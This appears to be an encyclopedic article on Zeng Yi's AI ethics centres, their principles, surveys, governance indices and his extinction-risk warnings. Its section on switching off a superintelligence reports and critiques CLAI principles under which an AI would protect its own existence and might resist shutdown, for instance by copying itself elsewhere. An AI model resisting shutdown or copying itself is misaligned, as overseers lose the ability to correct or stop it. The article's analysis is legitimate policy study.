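# Zeng Yi's AI ethics and safety centres, from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence to the Beijing AI safety institute

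## What was the ethics centre at the Beijing Academy of AI, and what did Zeng Yi do there?

Zeng Yi, whom English-language sources usually call Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CASIA) in Beijing. He designs AI systems modelled on the brain. Since 2018 he has also written ethical principles for AI and directed a series of centres on its ethics, governance and safety. One of the earliest belonged to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institution. In May 2019 BAAI released the Beijing AI Principles, a short statement on how people should develop, use and govern AI. Zeng led the drafting.

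### Zeng, CASIA and BAAI

CASIA is a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng joined it in 2012, according to the user-edited encyclopedia Baidu Baike, and directs its Brain-inspired Cognitive Intelligence Lab, according to his page on the lab's site, BrainCog. His main technical project uses spiking neural networks, in which artificial neurons exchange brief pulses much as biological ones do. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, a partner of his, describes the project as a path towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans in all cognitive abilities, whereas superintelligence surpasses them in all of these. So Zeng is trying to build AGI while also writing about its dangers. He also sits on China's national committee for AI governance and on expert groups on AI ethics at UNESCO and the World Health Organization.

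Beijing's science and technology commission and the city's Haidian district government set up the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in November 2018, with support from the national science ministry, leading universities and companies such as Baidu and Xiaomi. This account comes from ChinAI's *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of the researcher Jeffrey Ding's newsletter. Ding was unsure what BAAI contributed to leading technical research beyond money and publicity, but he exempted its work on ethics and safety from this criticism. The academy's dean was Huang Tiejun. Zeng's biographies list him as director of an ethics centre inside the academy, so Xinhua, the state news agency, overstated his position when it called him "BAAI director" in 2019.

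### An uncertain opening date and three English names

It is not clear when the centre opened, but it must have been in the roughly seventeen months between BAAI's founding and 29 April 2020. On that date the Future of Life Institute, a think tank on large-scale risks, published *Yi Zeng* (Gronlund, 2020), an interview about the pandemic which includes the earliest dated biography that names the centre. Accounts of the release of the Beijing AI Principles in May 2019 credit BAAI as a whole and do not mention an ethics centre, so they do not confirm that it opened then.

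Gronlund lists Zeng as director of the "Research Center for AI Ethics and Safety", but biographies differ on the centre's name. The Berggruen Institute's *Yi Zeng*, a profile from his fellowship there between 2018 and 2020, gives the name as "AI Ethics and Governance", as does TU Wien's undated *Yi Zeng*. An undated biography from the Swiss foundation GESDA matches the TU Wien text almost sentence for sentence but uses "AI Ethics and Safety". Since the two texts are nearly identical, the difference in name looks more like loose translation than a reorganisation.

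The name "AI Ethics and Sustainable Development" also exists in Chinese. Zeng signed an article on the Chinese news site Huanqiu, written shortly after 12 June 2020, as head of BAAI's 人工智能伦理与可持续发展中心 (centre for AI ethics and sustainable development). Later English biographies use the same name, including one from the Carnegie Council, which hosted him in April 2021. BAAI may therefore have renamed the centre in the spring of 2020, though no notice from the academy confirms this. *Translation Series on AI Ethics, Governance and Sustainable Development*, a project Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh started in 2021, still uses the older "Ethics and Safety".

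The new name does not indicate a retreat from safety. In October 2020 Zeng and two colleagues published an article, first in Japanese, on catastrophic risks ranging from COVID-19 to AGI.

Chinese uses 安全 (*anquan*) for both safety and security, as DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains, and the same word appears in the Chinese terms for cybersecurity and national security. For one sentence in a set of national AI principles from June 2019, DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) uses "safe/secure", while the Chinese Academy of Sciences (2019) uses "safety" in its English version. Zeng's own writing draws on both senses. In the Huanqiu article, he lists finding missing children, finding criminals, and protecting social and national 安全 among the good uses of face recognition, and there the word has to be translated as "security".

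### The Beijing AI Principles

Before the drafting, Zeng had already written and compared AI principles. He wrote a set of "Harmonious Artificial Intelligence Principles" alone in 2018. In January 2019 he and his CASIA colleagues Enmeng Lu and Cunqing Huangfu presented Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles, a project that collects and compares such statements from around the world. Both appear in *Ethical Principles, Norms and Specifications*, a publication list from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, which Zeng directs at CASIA. The comparison shaped his view of what a new set of principles was for. In *Building Ethical AI for the Human-AI Symbiotic Society*, slides from late 2020 that the German Ethics Council published, Zeng counted at least 76 proposals worldwide and found that none covered more than 70% of the finer topics. He concluded that the proposals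 complete one another and should not compete.

The Beijing principles came out on 25 May 2019, with Zeng as lead author and Lu as a participant. The full text, in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Beijing Artificial Intelligence Principles*, lists Peking University, Tsinghua University, CASIA, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology and an industry alliance as endorsers. Xinhua's *Beijing publishes AI ethical standards, calls for int'l cooperation* (2019) says that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent belonged to the alliance. Some accounts say simply that the three companies endorsed the principles, but an association's endorsement commits its members to less than their own would.

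There are fifteen principles, each one to three sentences long, in three groups:

| Group | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development (7) | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share |
| Use (3) | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed-consent; Education and Training |
| Governance (5) | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

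Much of this, including fairness, transparency, privacy and human dignity, was standard by 2019. Other points are more particular. Under "Informed-consent", the drafters want people to be able to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happens. Under "Optimizing Employment", they advise caution in promoting applications that could have a huge effect on jobs.

Two of the governance clauses matter for Zeng's later work, and their wording is weaker than summaries tend to suggest. "Long-term Planning" calls for continuous research on the potential risks of AGI, superintelligence and "Augmented Intelligence" (human abilities extended by technology). It also calls for considering "strategic designs" so that AI will always benefit society and nature. The clause does not limit the building of such systems, set a test that developers must pass first, or mention human extinction.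 It does put AGI and superintelligence on the research agenda of a document that China's leading universities endorsed. Zeng used almost the same terms in the April 2020 interview, where he asked Gronlund's readers for "strategic design and long-term research" against catastrophic risks on the way to AGI.

"Harmony and Cooperation" is about relations between institutions and countries. It calls for a governance system that crosses disciplines, sectors and regions, to avoid a "malicious AI race", share experience and cope jointly with AI's effects "with the philosophy of 'Optimizing Symbiosis'". The text does not define the phrase, but it appears to mean symbiosis between human parties. That reading fits Zeng's comment to Xinhua at the time that he hoped for cooperation among organisations and countries "to achieve harmony and optimal symbiosis". By November 2019, however, he was speaking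 of a shared future of "Human-AI Symbiosis" at the launch of a joint centre between the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance and Cambridge. In the 2020 slides, he traces the idea to Confucian harmony, which he extends from the family and the state to relations between humans and AI, though the fuller theory came later.

These readings are based on the English version, which is probably reliable. The blogger greentfrapp (2019), in *Beijing's AI Principles*, compared it with the Chinese original and found no significant difference apart from some mistranslations.

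### Voluntary principles and the call for detail

The principles are weak as an instrument of governance. Nobody has to sign them, signatories have no duty to report, and the text sets no penalties and names no body to hear complaints. Within weeks, TechNode's *Beijing AI principles a step in the right direction* (2019), a commentary from a news site that covers Chinese technology, pointed out that this was not a central government document and that it lacked concrete steps for implementation. But the commentary credited the drafters with good faith and preferred their text to the AI principles that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, had issued days earlier, partly because the Beijing text acknowledged the risks of AGI and superintelligence.

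TechNode's harder objection was that the Chinese state was using AI for mass surveillance, including of particular ethnic groups, which made it difficult to take a promise to respect privacy and rights seriously. The principles do little to answer this objection. They make no exception for the state, but they don't specifically address its use of AI either. They are also voluntary and endorsed by research institutes, so they do not bind the police.

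The drafters saw that fifteen general statements would not be enough. "Subdivision and Implementation" calls for more specific guidelines for particular fields and for active implementation throughout an AI system's life cycle. Zeng took this up in public within months. The University of Tokyo's *イ・ゼン教授講演会「中国のAI原則」* (2019), the notice for a lecture he gave that December, announces a discussion of how Chinese principles "can go into subdomains" and gain a technical grounding.

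The clearest product at BAAI was a set of principles on AI for children, which BAAI and its partners released on 14 September 2020. Zeng, Kang Sun and Enmeng Lu wrote them. According to Foreign Policy News' *Artificial Intelligence for children*, Zeng presented them as an example of applying broad principles to secondary domains and specific groups of people. The principles consist of 19 points under four headings: values, children's rights, developers' responsibilities and governance. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Artificial Intelligence for Children* lists fifteen endorsers. This time companies signed in their own names, including the phone maker Xiaomi, the face-recognition firm Megvii and the tutoring company TAL.

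The children's text is more specific than the 2019 principles. Under it, developers should collect only data that is "legal, proper and necessary", with a guardian's informed consent, and families should be able to refuse, have data erased and revoke permission. Children should know when they are dealing with a machine. The text also calls for legislation, and for strict review that would "severely punish" people who use AI to infringe children's rights, but this is a request to lawmakers, and the document has no more force of its own than the 2019 principles.

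The principles that fifteen organisations endorsed do not mention face or emotion recognition in classrooms, although Zeng's standard example of bad AI for children was cameras that read pupils' faces in class to judge their attention or mood. In the Huanqiu article he argued that such systems, even if accurate, risk invading pupils' privacy and could turn them against AI altogether. In his slides he imagined a child who grows up under this technology and takes revenge by inventing a way to defeat it. A reader could derive an objection to the cameras from the points on dignity and privacy, but a vendor could also sign the principles without giving anything up.

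It is safer to call the principles the first in China than the first in the world. A Foreign Policy News article, whose author was based at CASIA, reported that no ethical principles on AI and children existed anywhere in the world, but UNICEF released a full draft of its *Policy guidance on AI for children* (2020) in the same month.

### Sustainable development

The centre's other area of work was the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the United Nations' targets for 2030 on matters such as poverty, health, education and climate. Zeng argued in the Huanqiu article that an AI system does not serve a goal merely because it operates in that field, and that it should be judged by its lasting effects on society and nature. He counted classroom face recognition as a failure on education, even though it is educational technology. He applied the same reasoning to the pandemic. Health data that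 agencies had collected in the emergency served the public, but reusing it afterwards without fresh consent would not, and smartphone health codes did little for old people who had no phone.

The centre had already studied privacy in a survey on face recognition and public health, which it ran with Zeng's China-UK centre at CASIA. In his slides, Zeng describes what appears to be the same study, with 1,137 participants from every Chinese province and some Chinese speakers abroad, and reports that people still cared about privacy during the pandemic.

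In the same article he proposed that China set up a think tank and an online library of cases on AI for the SDGs, open to the whole world and especially useful to poorer countries. An AI for SDGs Cooperation Network existed by 14 September 2020, when Zeng set out plans for its working group on children. The group was to collect cases of good and bad use, encourage companies to protect children's rights, and supply material to policymakers. A think tank had opened by the end of the year, and according to Zeng's slides, Fabrizio Hochschild, a UN Under-Secretary-General, was at its launch. His presence is not evidence that the UN was a partner, and the exact dates and the network's first members are hard to establish. That December, Zeng justified the effort by saying that his group's initial count of more than eight million papers in AI and computer science had found only 0.1% that related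 to the goals, according to Pandaily's *UNDP Supports Tsinghua University in Organizing Global Dialogue on AI Cooperation*. The network was not BAAI's alone, since the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance at CASIA also lists it among its efforts.

### From Beijing principles to national norms

The national AI governance committee issued its own, separate principles on 17 June 2019, about three weeks after the Beijing release, with Zeng as one of the main authors. Their clause on the distant future is softer, referring to the risks of more advanced AI without using the words AGI or superintelligence. In September 2021 the same committee, again with Zeng among the authors, published ethical norms with 18 specific requirements for those who manage, develop, supply and use AI. China's Ministry of Science and Technology's *《新一代人工智能伦理规范》发布* (2021) describes the norms as ethical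 guidance, meant to refine and implement the national principles, not the Beijing ones. Zeng is the visible link between the Beijing and national texts. The Beijing principles plausibly influenced the national ones, but this is unproven.

Zeng went on to address narrower topics, with a declaration on brain-computer interfaces in 2021 and principles on AI for climate action and for biodiversity in 2022. Sun and Lu were still among the contributors.

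## How did the work move to the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Center for Long-term AI?

Zeng was a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (CAS) throughout this period, including while he worked at BAAI. For at least part of 2020 he directed an ethics centre at each institution. By January 2023 a long published list of his posts did not include BAAI, and he and two colleagues were writing as the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence (CLAI). It is fairly clear what these centres produced, but much less clear when and why the arrangement changed.

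### Two ethics centres at once

In November 2019 CASIA and the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge opened the China-UK Research Centre for AI Ethics and Governance in Beijing. Zeng led it with the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price. At the ceremony Price exchanged copies of an agreement with a CASIA vice-president, according to the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, so the Chinese partner was CASIA, not BAAI.

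The Leverhulme Centre's biography of Zeng lists him as co-director of the China-UK centre and founding director of BAAI's ethics centre. It also mentions the children's principles of September 2020, so he seems to have held both posts at least until then. TU Wien also lists both posts.

By June 2022 he had a different title at CASIA, director of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance (the CAS ethics centre), according to Zhang (2022) in the China Daily report *Analyst seeks bigger role for AI in development*. This may be the China-UK centre under a broader name. The CAS ethics centre's website carries news of the 2019 launch, and its undated *Team* page lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Danit Gal, a speaker at the first China-UK workshop, as collaborating fellows. But three other fellows come from universities in Munich, Eindhoven and Pretoria, and no announcement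 links the two centres.

The sustainable development work continued at CASIA. At the June 2022 event, Zeng said that only about 1% of English-language research on AI related directly to the UN goals. This figure is not comparable with the 0.1% he gave in December 2020, which was a share of a wider body of papers. Zhang reports that Zeng's team had begun a project on AI and climate change in 2022.

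### The departure from BAAI

It is not known when Zeng left BAAI. One undated version of his BrainCog page lists the BAAI ethics centre but not the CAS one, and another lists the CAS centre but not the BAAI one. The Carnegie Council's biography, from around April 2021, still includes the BAAI post. A CLAI document of January 2023 describes Zeng's positions at length in its list of drafters and credits him with the Beijing AI Principles, but includes no post at BAAI. If both biographies were accurate and complete, he gave up the post between those dates. The China Daily report does not narrow the range, since newspapers rarely give more than one or two of a speaker's titles.

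Neither Zeng nor BAAI appears to have publicly given a reason. It is also unclear whether somebody else took over the BAAI ethics centre or the academy closed it.

### What kind of body is CLAI?

*Principles on Symbiosis for Natural Life and Living AI*, dated January 2023, proposes how humans and future AI might live together. It is the earliest dated work that CLAI published under its own name, although it appeared on the CAS ethics centre's website. CLAI may be older. In 2023, Zeng and Kang Sun credited CLAI researchers with helping to design and run a 2021 survey, but they may have used their colleagues' affiliation at the time of writing. The UN Institute for Disarmament Research, where Zeng is a senior fellow, calls him CLAI's founding director but gives no founding date.

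CLAI's legal form and regular funding are also unknown. CLAI could be a company, a registered non-profit or only a name that Zeng's group uses. The CAS ethics centre's status is clearer because CASIA, a state research institute, hosts it. In joint publications, the authors put "Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences" after the ethics centre's name but not after CLAI's, which suggests that they regard CLAI as separate.

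News reports have blurred the distinction between the two centres. Zhao (2024), in *Index reflects nation's strength in AI governance*, named both in one sentence that ended "under the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation", which could apply to both or only to the second. Zawya's rewrite of that China Daily story, *China emerges as leader in AI development and governance*, put both under the institute. *Survey*, an article from the American think tank the Jamestown Foundation on how elite Chinese students see AI risk, describes CLAI as a Beijing-based research organisation run by Zeng, but none of these sources establishes its legal status.

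Even if CLAI is legally separate, it is hardly independent in its people. The January 2023 principles had three main drafters:

| Drafter | Post at CLAI | Post at CASIA in the same list | Earlier principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi Zeng | Director | Professor; director of the CAS ethics centre | Lead author of the Beijing AI Principles and the children's principles |
| Enmeng Lu | Senior research fellow | Research engineer | Contributor to both |
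| Kang Sun | Senior research fellow | None | Contributor to the children's principles |

The CAS ethics centre's *Team* page lists Sun as an assistant professor at CASIA, though it gives no date. He otherwise appears to be the only drafter who worked solely for CLAI. CLAI thus began publishing with a team that had already written principles together in the BAAI years.

CLAI can publish under a name that does not include a state institute, and it may control its own budget. But it shares a director and some staff with the CAS ethics centre, so it is not an outside check on that centre, and agreement between them counts as one opinion.

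### Should anyone build strong AI?

One project spanned the change of institutions. In *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, Zeng and Sun (2023) reported on a survey they carried out between 18 May and 14 July 2021. Huang Tiejun, BAAI's dean, had joined the first discussions and helped them reach other organisations. The paper, published in March 2023, lists their affiliations as CLAI and CASIA, and they thanked Huang and BAAI in it.

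The survey had 13 questions on "strong AI", by which the authors mean both AGI and superintelligence. The team posted it online, shared it on the messaging app WeChat and collected 1,032 valid responses. About 29% of respondents were AI scholars or developers, and 63 respondents had honours from BAAI or one of three professional associations. The sample includes only people the team could reach who chose to answer, so it does not represent the Chinese public or Chinese AI researchers.

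About 77% of respondents thought people should develop strong AI, and 68% thought it would pose an existential risk to humans. If both figures are shares of everyone who took part, at least 45% gave both answers. Support for development was lowest among scholars in the humanities and social sciences, at 64%, but there were only about 55 of them. Around 69% of all respondents believed strong AI could coexist harmoniously with humans, which may help explain why so many supported developing it despite the risk.

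The findings on timing are less useful. The most popular date for the arrival of strong AI was 2050. Zeng and Sun also report that 89% chose "after 2120" or an earlier date. They compare this with a foreign survey whose 90% mark was around 2109, and suggest that Chinese scholars expected strong AI somewhat later. But "after 2120" has no upper limit, so the 89% appears to be everyone who did not answer "never", and it can't be used to compare dates.

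The paper concludes that preventing strong AI would go against the majority's view, and it calls for early research into the risks of strong AI. That majority includes only people who happened to answer the survey in 2021, before ChatGPT was released.

### The pause letter

CLAI and the CAS ethics centre ran their next survey much faster. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that called on laboratories to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. By 4 April the two centres had 566 anonymous answers to an online questionnaire. The results are in the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (2023):

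| View of a six-month pause | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Support it for systems more powerful than GPT-4 | 27.39% |
| Support it for all large AI models | 5.65% |
| Oppose it | 30.57% |
| Do not believe it would be effective | 29.51% |

The remaining 7% or so are unexplained. Supporters of some kind of pause slightly outnumbered opponents, but neither group was close to a majority. People who worked on large models were the most opposed, at 46%.

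Agreement was much wider on whether every large model used in social services should have a mandatory framework for ethics, safety and governance. About 91% of all respondents, and 81% of those working on large models, wanted one. The paper calls this a consensus and presents such a framework as the respondents' preferred solution. However, the question did not specify what a framework would contain or what it would cost developers, so the proposal was much easier to agree to than a pause.

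The Jamestown Foundation compares these numbers with a poll by the research group Rethink Priorities, which estimated that 51% of American adults would support a pause and 25% would oppose it. The surveys are hard to compare, though the gap may be real. CLAI's respondents could answer that a pause would not work, which probably drew both supporters and opponents of a pause. They were also unusually familiar with the technology, as 85% had used products based on large models.

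### The AGILE Index

The largest joint project is the AGILE Index, which scores countries on AI governance. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2024* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2024) covered 14 countries: the G7, the five original BRICS members, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) extended the index to 40.

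The index has four parts, which the authors call pillars:

- Development level covers AI research, computing infrastructure and industry.
- Governance environment covers recorded AI incidents and how well prepared a country is to govern in general.
- Governance instruments include strategies, standards, laws and participation in international bodies.
- Governance effectiveness includes public trust in AI, the share of women in the field, open models and research on governance.

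For most numerical data, the authors start by measuring how far a country lies from the average:

score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − mean) ÷ standard deviation

They limit results to between 0 and 100. An average country gets 50, however good or bad the average is. Extreme values can hide differences between the other countries. In the 2024 edition's worked example, the United States had 255 important machine-learning systems, China 44 and Japan 2, but the formula gave China 54 and Japan 39. They therefore repeat the calculation without the highest scorers, which gives China 65 and Japan 15. Where size matters, they average a country's score for the total with its score per person or relative to GDP. Yes-or-no items, such as whether a country has an AI strategy, score 100 or 0. They then average indicators into dimensions, dimensions into pillars, and the four pillars, weighted equally,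 into the final score.

Averaging the scores fits poorly with the index's principle that "the level of governance should match the level of development", because a country with a huge AI industry and few rules can score as well as one that is moderate on both. The 2025 edition partly makes up for this by sorting countries into types, including "Governance Shortfallers" such as Ireland and Israel, where rules lag behind the technology.

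The equal weights also affect one of the main findings, that richer countries tend to score higher. In 2025 the high-income group's average was 24 points above the other countries' on development and 20 points above on instruments, but slightly below on the other two pillars. The resulting gap in the final score is about ten points, and six of those come from the development pillar, which reflects how much AI a country has rather than how well it governs it.

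| | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 14 | 40 |
| Dimensions and indicators | 18 and 39 | 17 and 43 |
| First and second place | United States (72.3), China (68.5) | China, United States |
| Institutions named | CLAI; CAS ethics centre | CLAI; Beijing-AISI; Beijing Key Laboratory of Safe AI and Superalignment; CAS ethics centre |
| Funding | National science and technology grant | The same grant; Beijing's science and technology commission |
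| Copyright holder | CLAI | CLAI |

Zeng and colleagues attribute the swap at the top of the ranking mainly to the repeal of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which lowered the American score for legislation, and to China's "more consistent and stable" policies. The lower score is hard to reconcile with their appendix, which still uses the United States as an example of a country that earns the full 100 points for comprehensive AI law.

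A team with Chinese state funding that ranks China first invites suspicion, though the same team ranked the United States first a year earlier and publishes its method. The choice of indicators matters more. For example, the index counts public optimism about AI as effective governance, which helps China, whose effectiveness score of 82 was the highest of the 14 countries in 2024. People may trust AI because their government controls it well, or because they have heard little about its failures. Discussing the first edition, Zeng told the Global Times that China still had to catch up in computing power and data infrastructure (*Chinese researchers release AI governance index, with China ranking in first echelon*, 2024).

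Figures from different editions are not always comparable. The first put governance papers at 3% to 4% of all AI publications and the second at about 14%, mostly because the authors had changed how they identified such papers. Abroad, the World Economic Forum's *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* (2025) presents the index as the latest of several attempts to measure AI governance.

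Zeng also leads the two new institutions listed on the 2025 edition. He is founding dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) and directs the key laboratory, whose name refers to the problem of getting AI that is more capable than humans to act according to human values. Nine of Zeng's twelve co-authors in 2025 had worked on the first edition. Lu's listed affiliation changed from CASIA to Beijing-AISI, and only two of the twelve were listed under CLAI.

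Between the two editions, Zeng's team released an offshoot, the *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025). Zeng signed its foreword for the CAS ethics centre, the key laboratory and Beijing-AISI, but not for CLAI. The index ranks the same number of countries, 40, with the United States first at 76.0, Britain second at 74.6 and China third at 72.7. One of its six pillars is preparation against existential risk. Government planning makes up 60% of that pillar, and the team found that no government, including China's, had a strategy. The other 40% comes from the Future of Life Institute's grades for AI companies. Anthropic got the highest grade, a D+, and Zhipu AI, the only Chinese company graded, got an F.

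## What do Zeng's centres say about long-term risk and about humans living with AI?

The 2019 Beijing principles, which Zeng helped draft, cover superintelligence in one clause and symbiosis in half a sentence. Over the next six years, he and his colleagues developed both ideas at length. They came to believe that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, but also that it would be a living being with which humans should share a society. In much of their later writing, they try to reconcile these two claims, which are in tension.

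### Tools, partners or enemies

At a German Ethics Council forum in November 2020, Zeng showed a slide with three possible relationships between humans and AI, in which AI is a tool, a partner, or a competitor and enemy. A note next to the last option read "Most Countries in Western Society". He cited no evidence for this, and some of the Western schools he listed elsewhere in the talk, such as Stanford's "human-centered" AI, fit better under "tool".

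Zeng himself hoped that humans and AI would be partners. Besides Confucian harmony, he drew on the Japanese idea of *wa*, in which members of a group put a harmonious community before their own interests, and on the African philosophy of *ubuntu*, "I am because we are". He already thought of advanced AI as alive, since on another slide machines become more like humans and humans more like machines until both end up as "Super Intelligent Conscious Living Becomings".

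The slides do not mention extinction. Their main example of a deadly AI is the route-planning software used by Chinese food delivery companies. The software kept cutting the time allowed for each trip, and riders who fell behind lost money, which pushed them to break traffic rules. Zeng argued that such systems do not know what it means to kill people.

### A society with nine forms of life

CLAI's symbiosis principles of January 2023, on the website of the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance, begin with a prediction. Humans will probably lose their place at the top of the intelligence pyramid. Zeng, Lu and Sun then describe five forms of intelligent life that would make up the "human-based" core of a future society:

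- humans as evolution produced them
- humans with "Augmented Intelligence", for example through a brain-computer interface
- digital humans, meaning copies of people made by simulating a brain or uploading a consciousness
- AGI
- superintelligence

Non-human animals, plants, artificial animals and artificial plants bring the total to nine, and the drafters leave room for more. The list excludes almost all of today's AI, which they class as "machine intelligence", a lifeless tool that serves the living.

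The 22 principles cover only relations within the core and between the core and other life:

| Who they bind | Principles |
|---|---|
| AGI and superintelligence (11) | Nature-inspired Humanization; Artificial Consciousness; Artificial Emotion; Empathy and Altruism; Safety; Respect for Privacy; Avoid Bias and Misunderstanding of Humans; Enabling Human Transformation; Common Morality and Ethics; Constraint mechanisms; Existence Protection |
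| Humans (6) | Respect for life; Empathy; Respect privacy for AI; Avoid Bias and Discrimination; Creators' responsibility; Legal Adaptation |
| Both (5) | Mutual Trust; Collaboration and Coordination; Promoting Sustainable Symbiosis; Respect for diversity of intelligence; Respect for values, rights, and autonomy |

Some of these are rules of conduct, such as the rule that humans should not do to AI what they would not want AI to do to them. Others are instructions to engineers. Under "Artificial Consciousness", researchers should gradually build conscious AI, because the drafters think a being with some consciousness can understand its situation and so make safer decisions. This is risky, because a conscious AI might also have its own interests to defend.

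### Switching off a superintelligence

Suppose a team of engineers believes a superintelligence is dangerous and wants to shut it down, although it has not harmed anyone yet.

Under "Existence Protection", the superintelligence must protect its own existence without endangering the existence of humans or other intelligent beings. It loses this protection if it breaks the law and a legal decision is then made not to keep it alive. There is no such decision in this case, so it may, and arguably must, resist by peaceful means, perhaps by copying itself to another data centre. The two sides disagree about whether the copying endangers humans. Isaac Asimov's fictional robots must also protect themselves, but only where this does not conflict with a human order, whereas none of the 22 principles requires AI to obey.

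Under "Respect for life", which binds the engineers, humans should not threaten the survival of AGI and superintelligence as "life groups" for humans' overall benefit, unless these groups pose an extreme existential risk to humans. Read strictly, this protects the group and not the individual, so the engineers could shut down one system for a lesser reason, though the drafters don't specify what would be enough. If the clause covers each individual system, the engineers need to show a threat of extinction before shutting one down, and they may not be able to do so in time.

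If a court ordered the shutdown, AGI and superintelligence would have to comply, because "Constraint mechanisms" requires them to obey the law. But "Legal Adaptation" says humans should write new laws for the mixed society, and "Collaboration and Coordination" says AGI and superintelligence should help write them. The superintelligence could therefore influence the rules for its own shutdown. The text also provides no emergency power to switch a system off before holding a hearing.

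The principles thus give a clear answer only after a legal ruling. Until then they give the AI much of the benefit of the doubt, when doubt should count against it if a mistake could lead to extinction.

### Would it be alive, and would it be kind?

The AI's claim to protection depends on its being alive, but the drafters stipulate that AGI and superintelligence "have life" without arguing for it. Their definition of AGI covers only cognitive abilities, and a system could match people at every cognitive task without being alive. Zeng supplies part of an argument in later work, where he says that real intelligence needs understanding, understanding needs thinking, and only something with a self can think. On this view, a machine without a self could not be AGI, however well it performed. The principles would then not cover a highly capable machine without a self, and there is no agreed test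 for whether a machine has one.

The drafters also expect superintelligence to be kind, reasoning that because it would surpass humans in every cognitive respect, it would probably far surpass them in empathy and altruism too. The standard objection, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A very intelligent system would be good at achieving its goals, whatever they were. The word "empathy" obscures this objection because it covers both knowing what others feel, which a good fraudster does well, and caring about it. Superintelligence would by definition be good at knowing what others feel, but it would not necessarily care.

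The principles do contain a reply. Under "Empathy and Altruism", developers should build AI to become steadily more altruistic. Under "Safety", AI must not harm humans or stand by while they come to harm, and it is also constrained by law. On this view, engineers have to build altruism in, and it does not necessarily come with intelligence. This is a much better position, but the 2023 text gives no method for building altruism in or checking that it is there. Laws restrain a superintelligence only if it chooses to obey them or humans can force it to.

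This is hard to reconcile with the Beijing principles of 2019, whose drafters wanted developers to make AI more controllable. They also wanted AI to serve humanity, which doesn't fit a being with dignity, autonomy, privacy and a duty to preserve itself. Most of the AI's rights are conditional on it not harming humans, which reduces the conflict. One could also read the 2019 demands as applying only to lifeless machine intelligence, but that would relax the demand for control just as AI became more capable than its makers, when losing control would be most dangerous.

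### The extinction warnings of 2023

Within months of the symbiosis principles, Zeng publicly warned about extinction. He signed the pause letter in the spring and then the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. Its single sentence begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Only three Chinese experts had endorsed the statement at its release, Zeng and Tsinghua University's Ya-Qin Zhang and Xianyuan Zhan, according to TechNode's *Leading experts warn of AI extinction risk backed by three Chinese researchers* (2023).

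Zeng gave his reasons in *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI*, a June 2023 article from the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance. In the long term, he wrote, superintelligence might see humans as humans see ants and compete with them for resources. But he thought existing kinds of AI posed a more urgent risk. They do not understand life and death, so they could threaten human survival by mistake, and people might not notice in time. This is the same argument as the one about the delivery riders, on a much larger scale. He also feared that AI would inflame hostility between people, and he proposed a Global AI Safety Committee that every country would join.

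On 18 July, Zeng briefed the UN Security Council at its first debate on AI, alongside Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic. According to the verbatim record, the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he warned that near-term and long-term AI both "carry a risk of causing human extinction". He explained the long-term risk by saying that people have given superintelligence no "practical reasons why it should protect humankind", and that finding a solution may take decades. He asked the Council to consider a working group on AI, and wanted humans to control every AI-enabled weapon and always make the final decision on nuclear weapons.

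Zeng was giving his personal view, and China's ambassador spoke separately. In its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1*, Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, saw the briefing as a sign of worry about catastrophic risk "within elite Chinese circles", but one adviser's speech is modest evidence for that.

The phrase about "practical reasons" is hard to reconcile with the January text. If superintelligence will probably be far more altruistic than humans, it hardly needs to be given a reason to protect them. Zeng seems to think its goodwill depends on how humans behave. He told the Council that people might have to change how they treat one another, other species and the environment. In a November 2025 lecture, according to the Yenching Academy's *Global Governance of AI for Sustainable Development and for All*, he asked whether people who fear superintelligence had ever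 thought of protecting ants.

This is a fair challenge to human consistency but a weak prediction, because a superintelligence would have no obvious motive to reward humans for being kind to ants. It might learn from their example if developers train it on records of human behaviour, but it could learn how humans behave without adopting their standards.

### Red lines in case kindness fails

Zeng also signed three statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and foreign scientists, according to FAR.AI's page *International Dialogues on AI Safety*. In the Beijing statement of March 2024, the signatories set five red lines for AI. AI should not copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its overseers.

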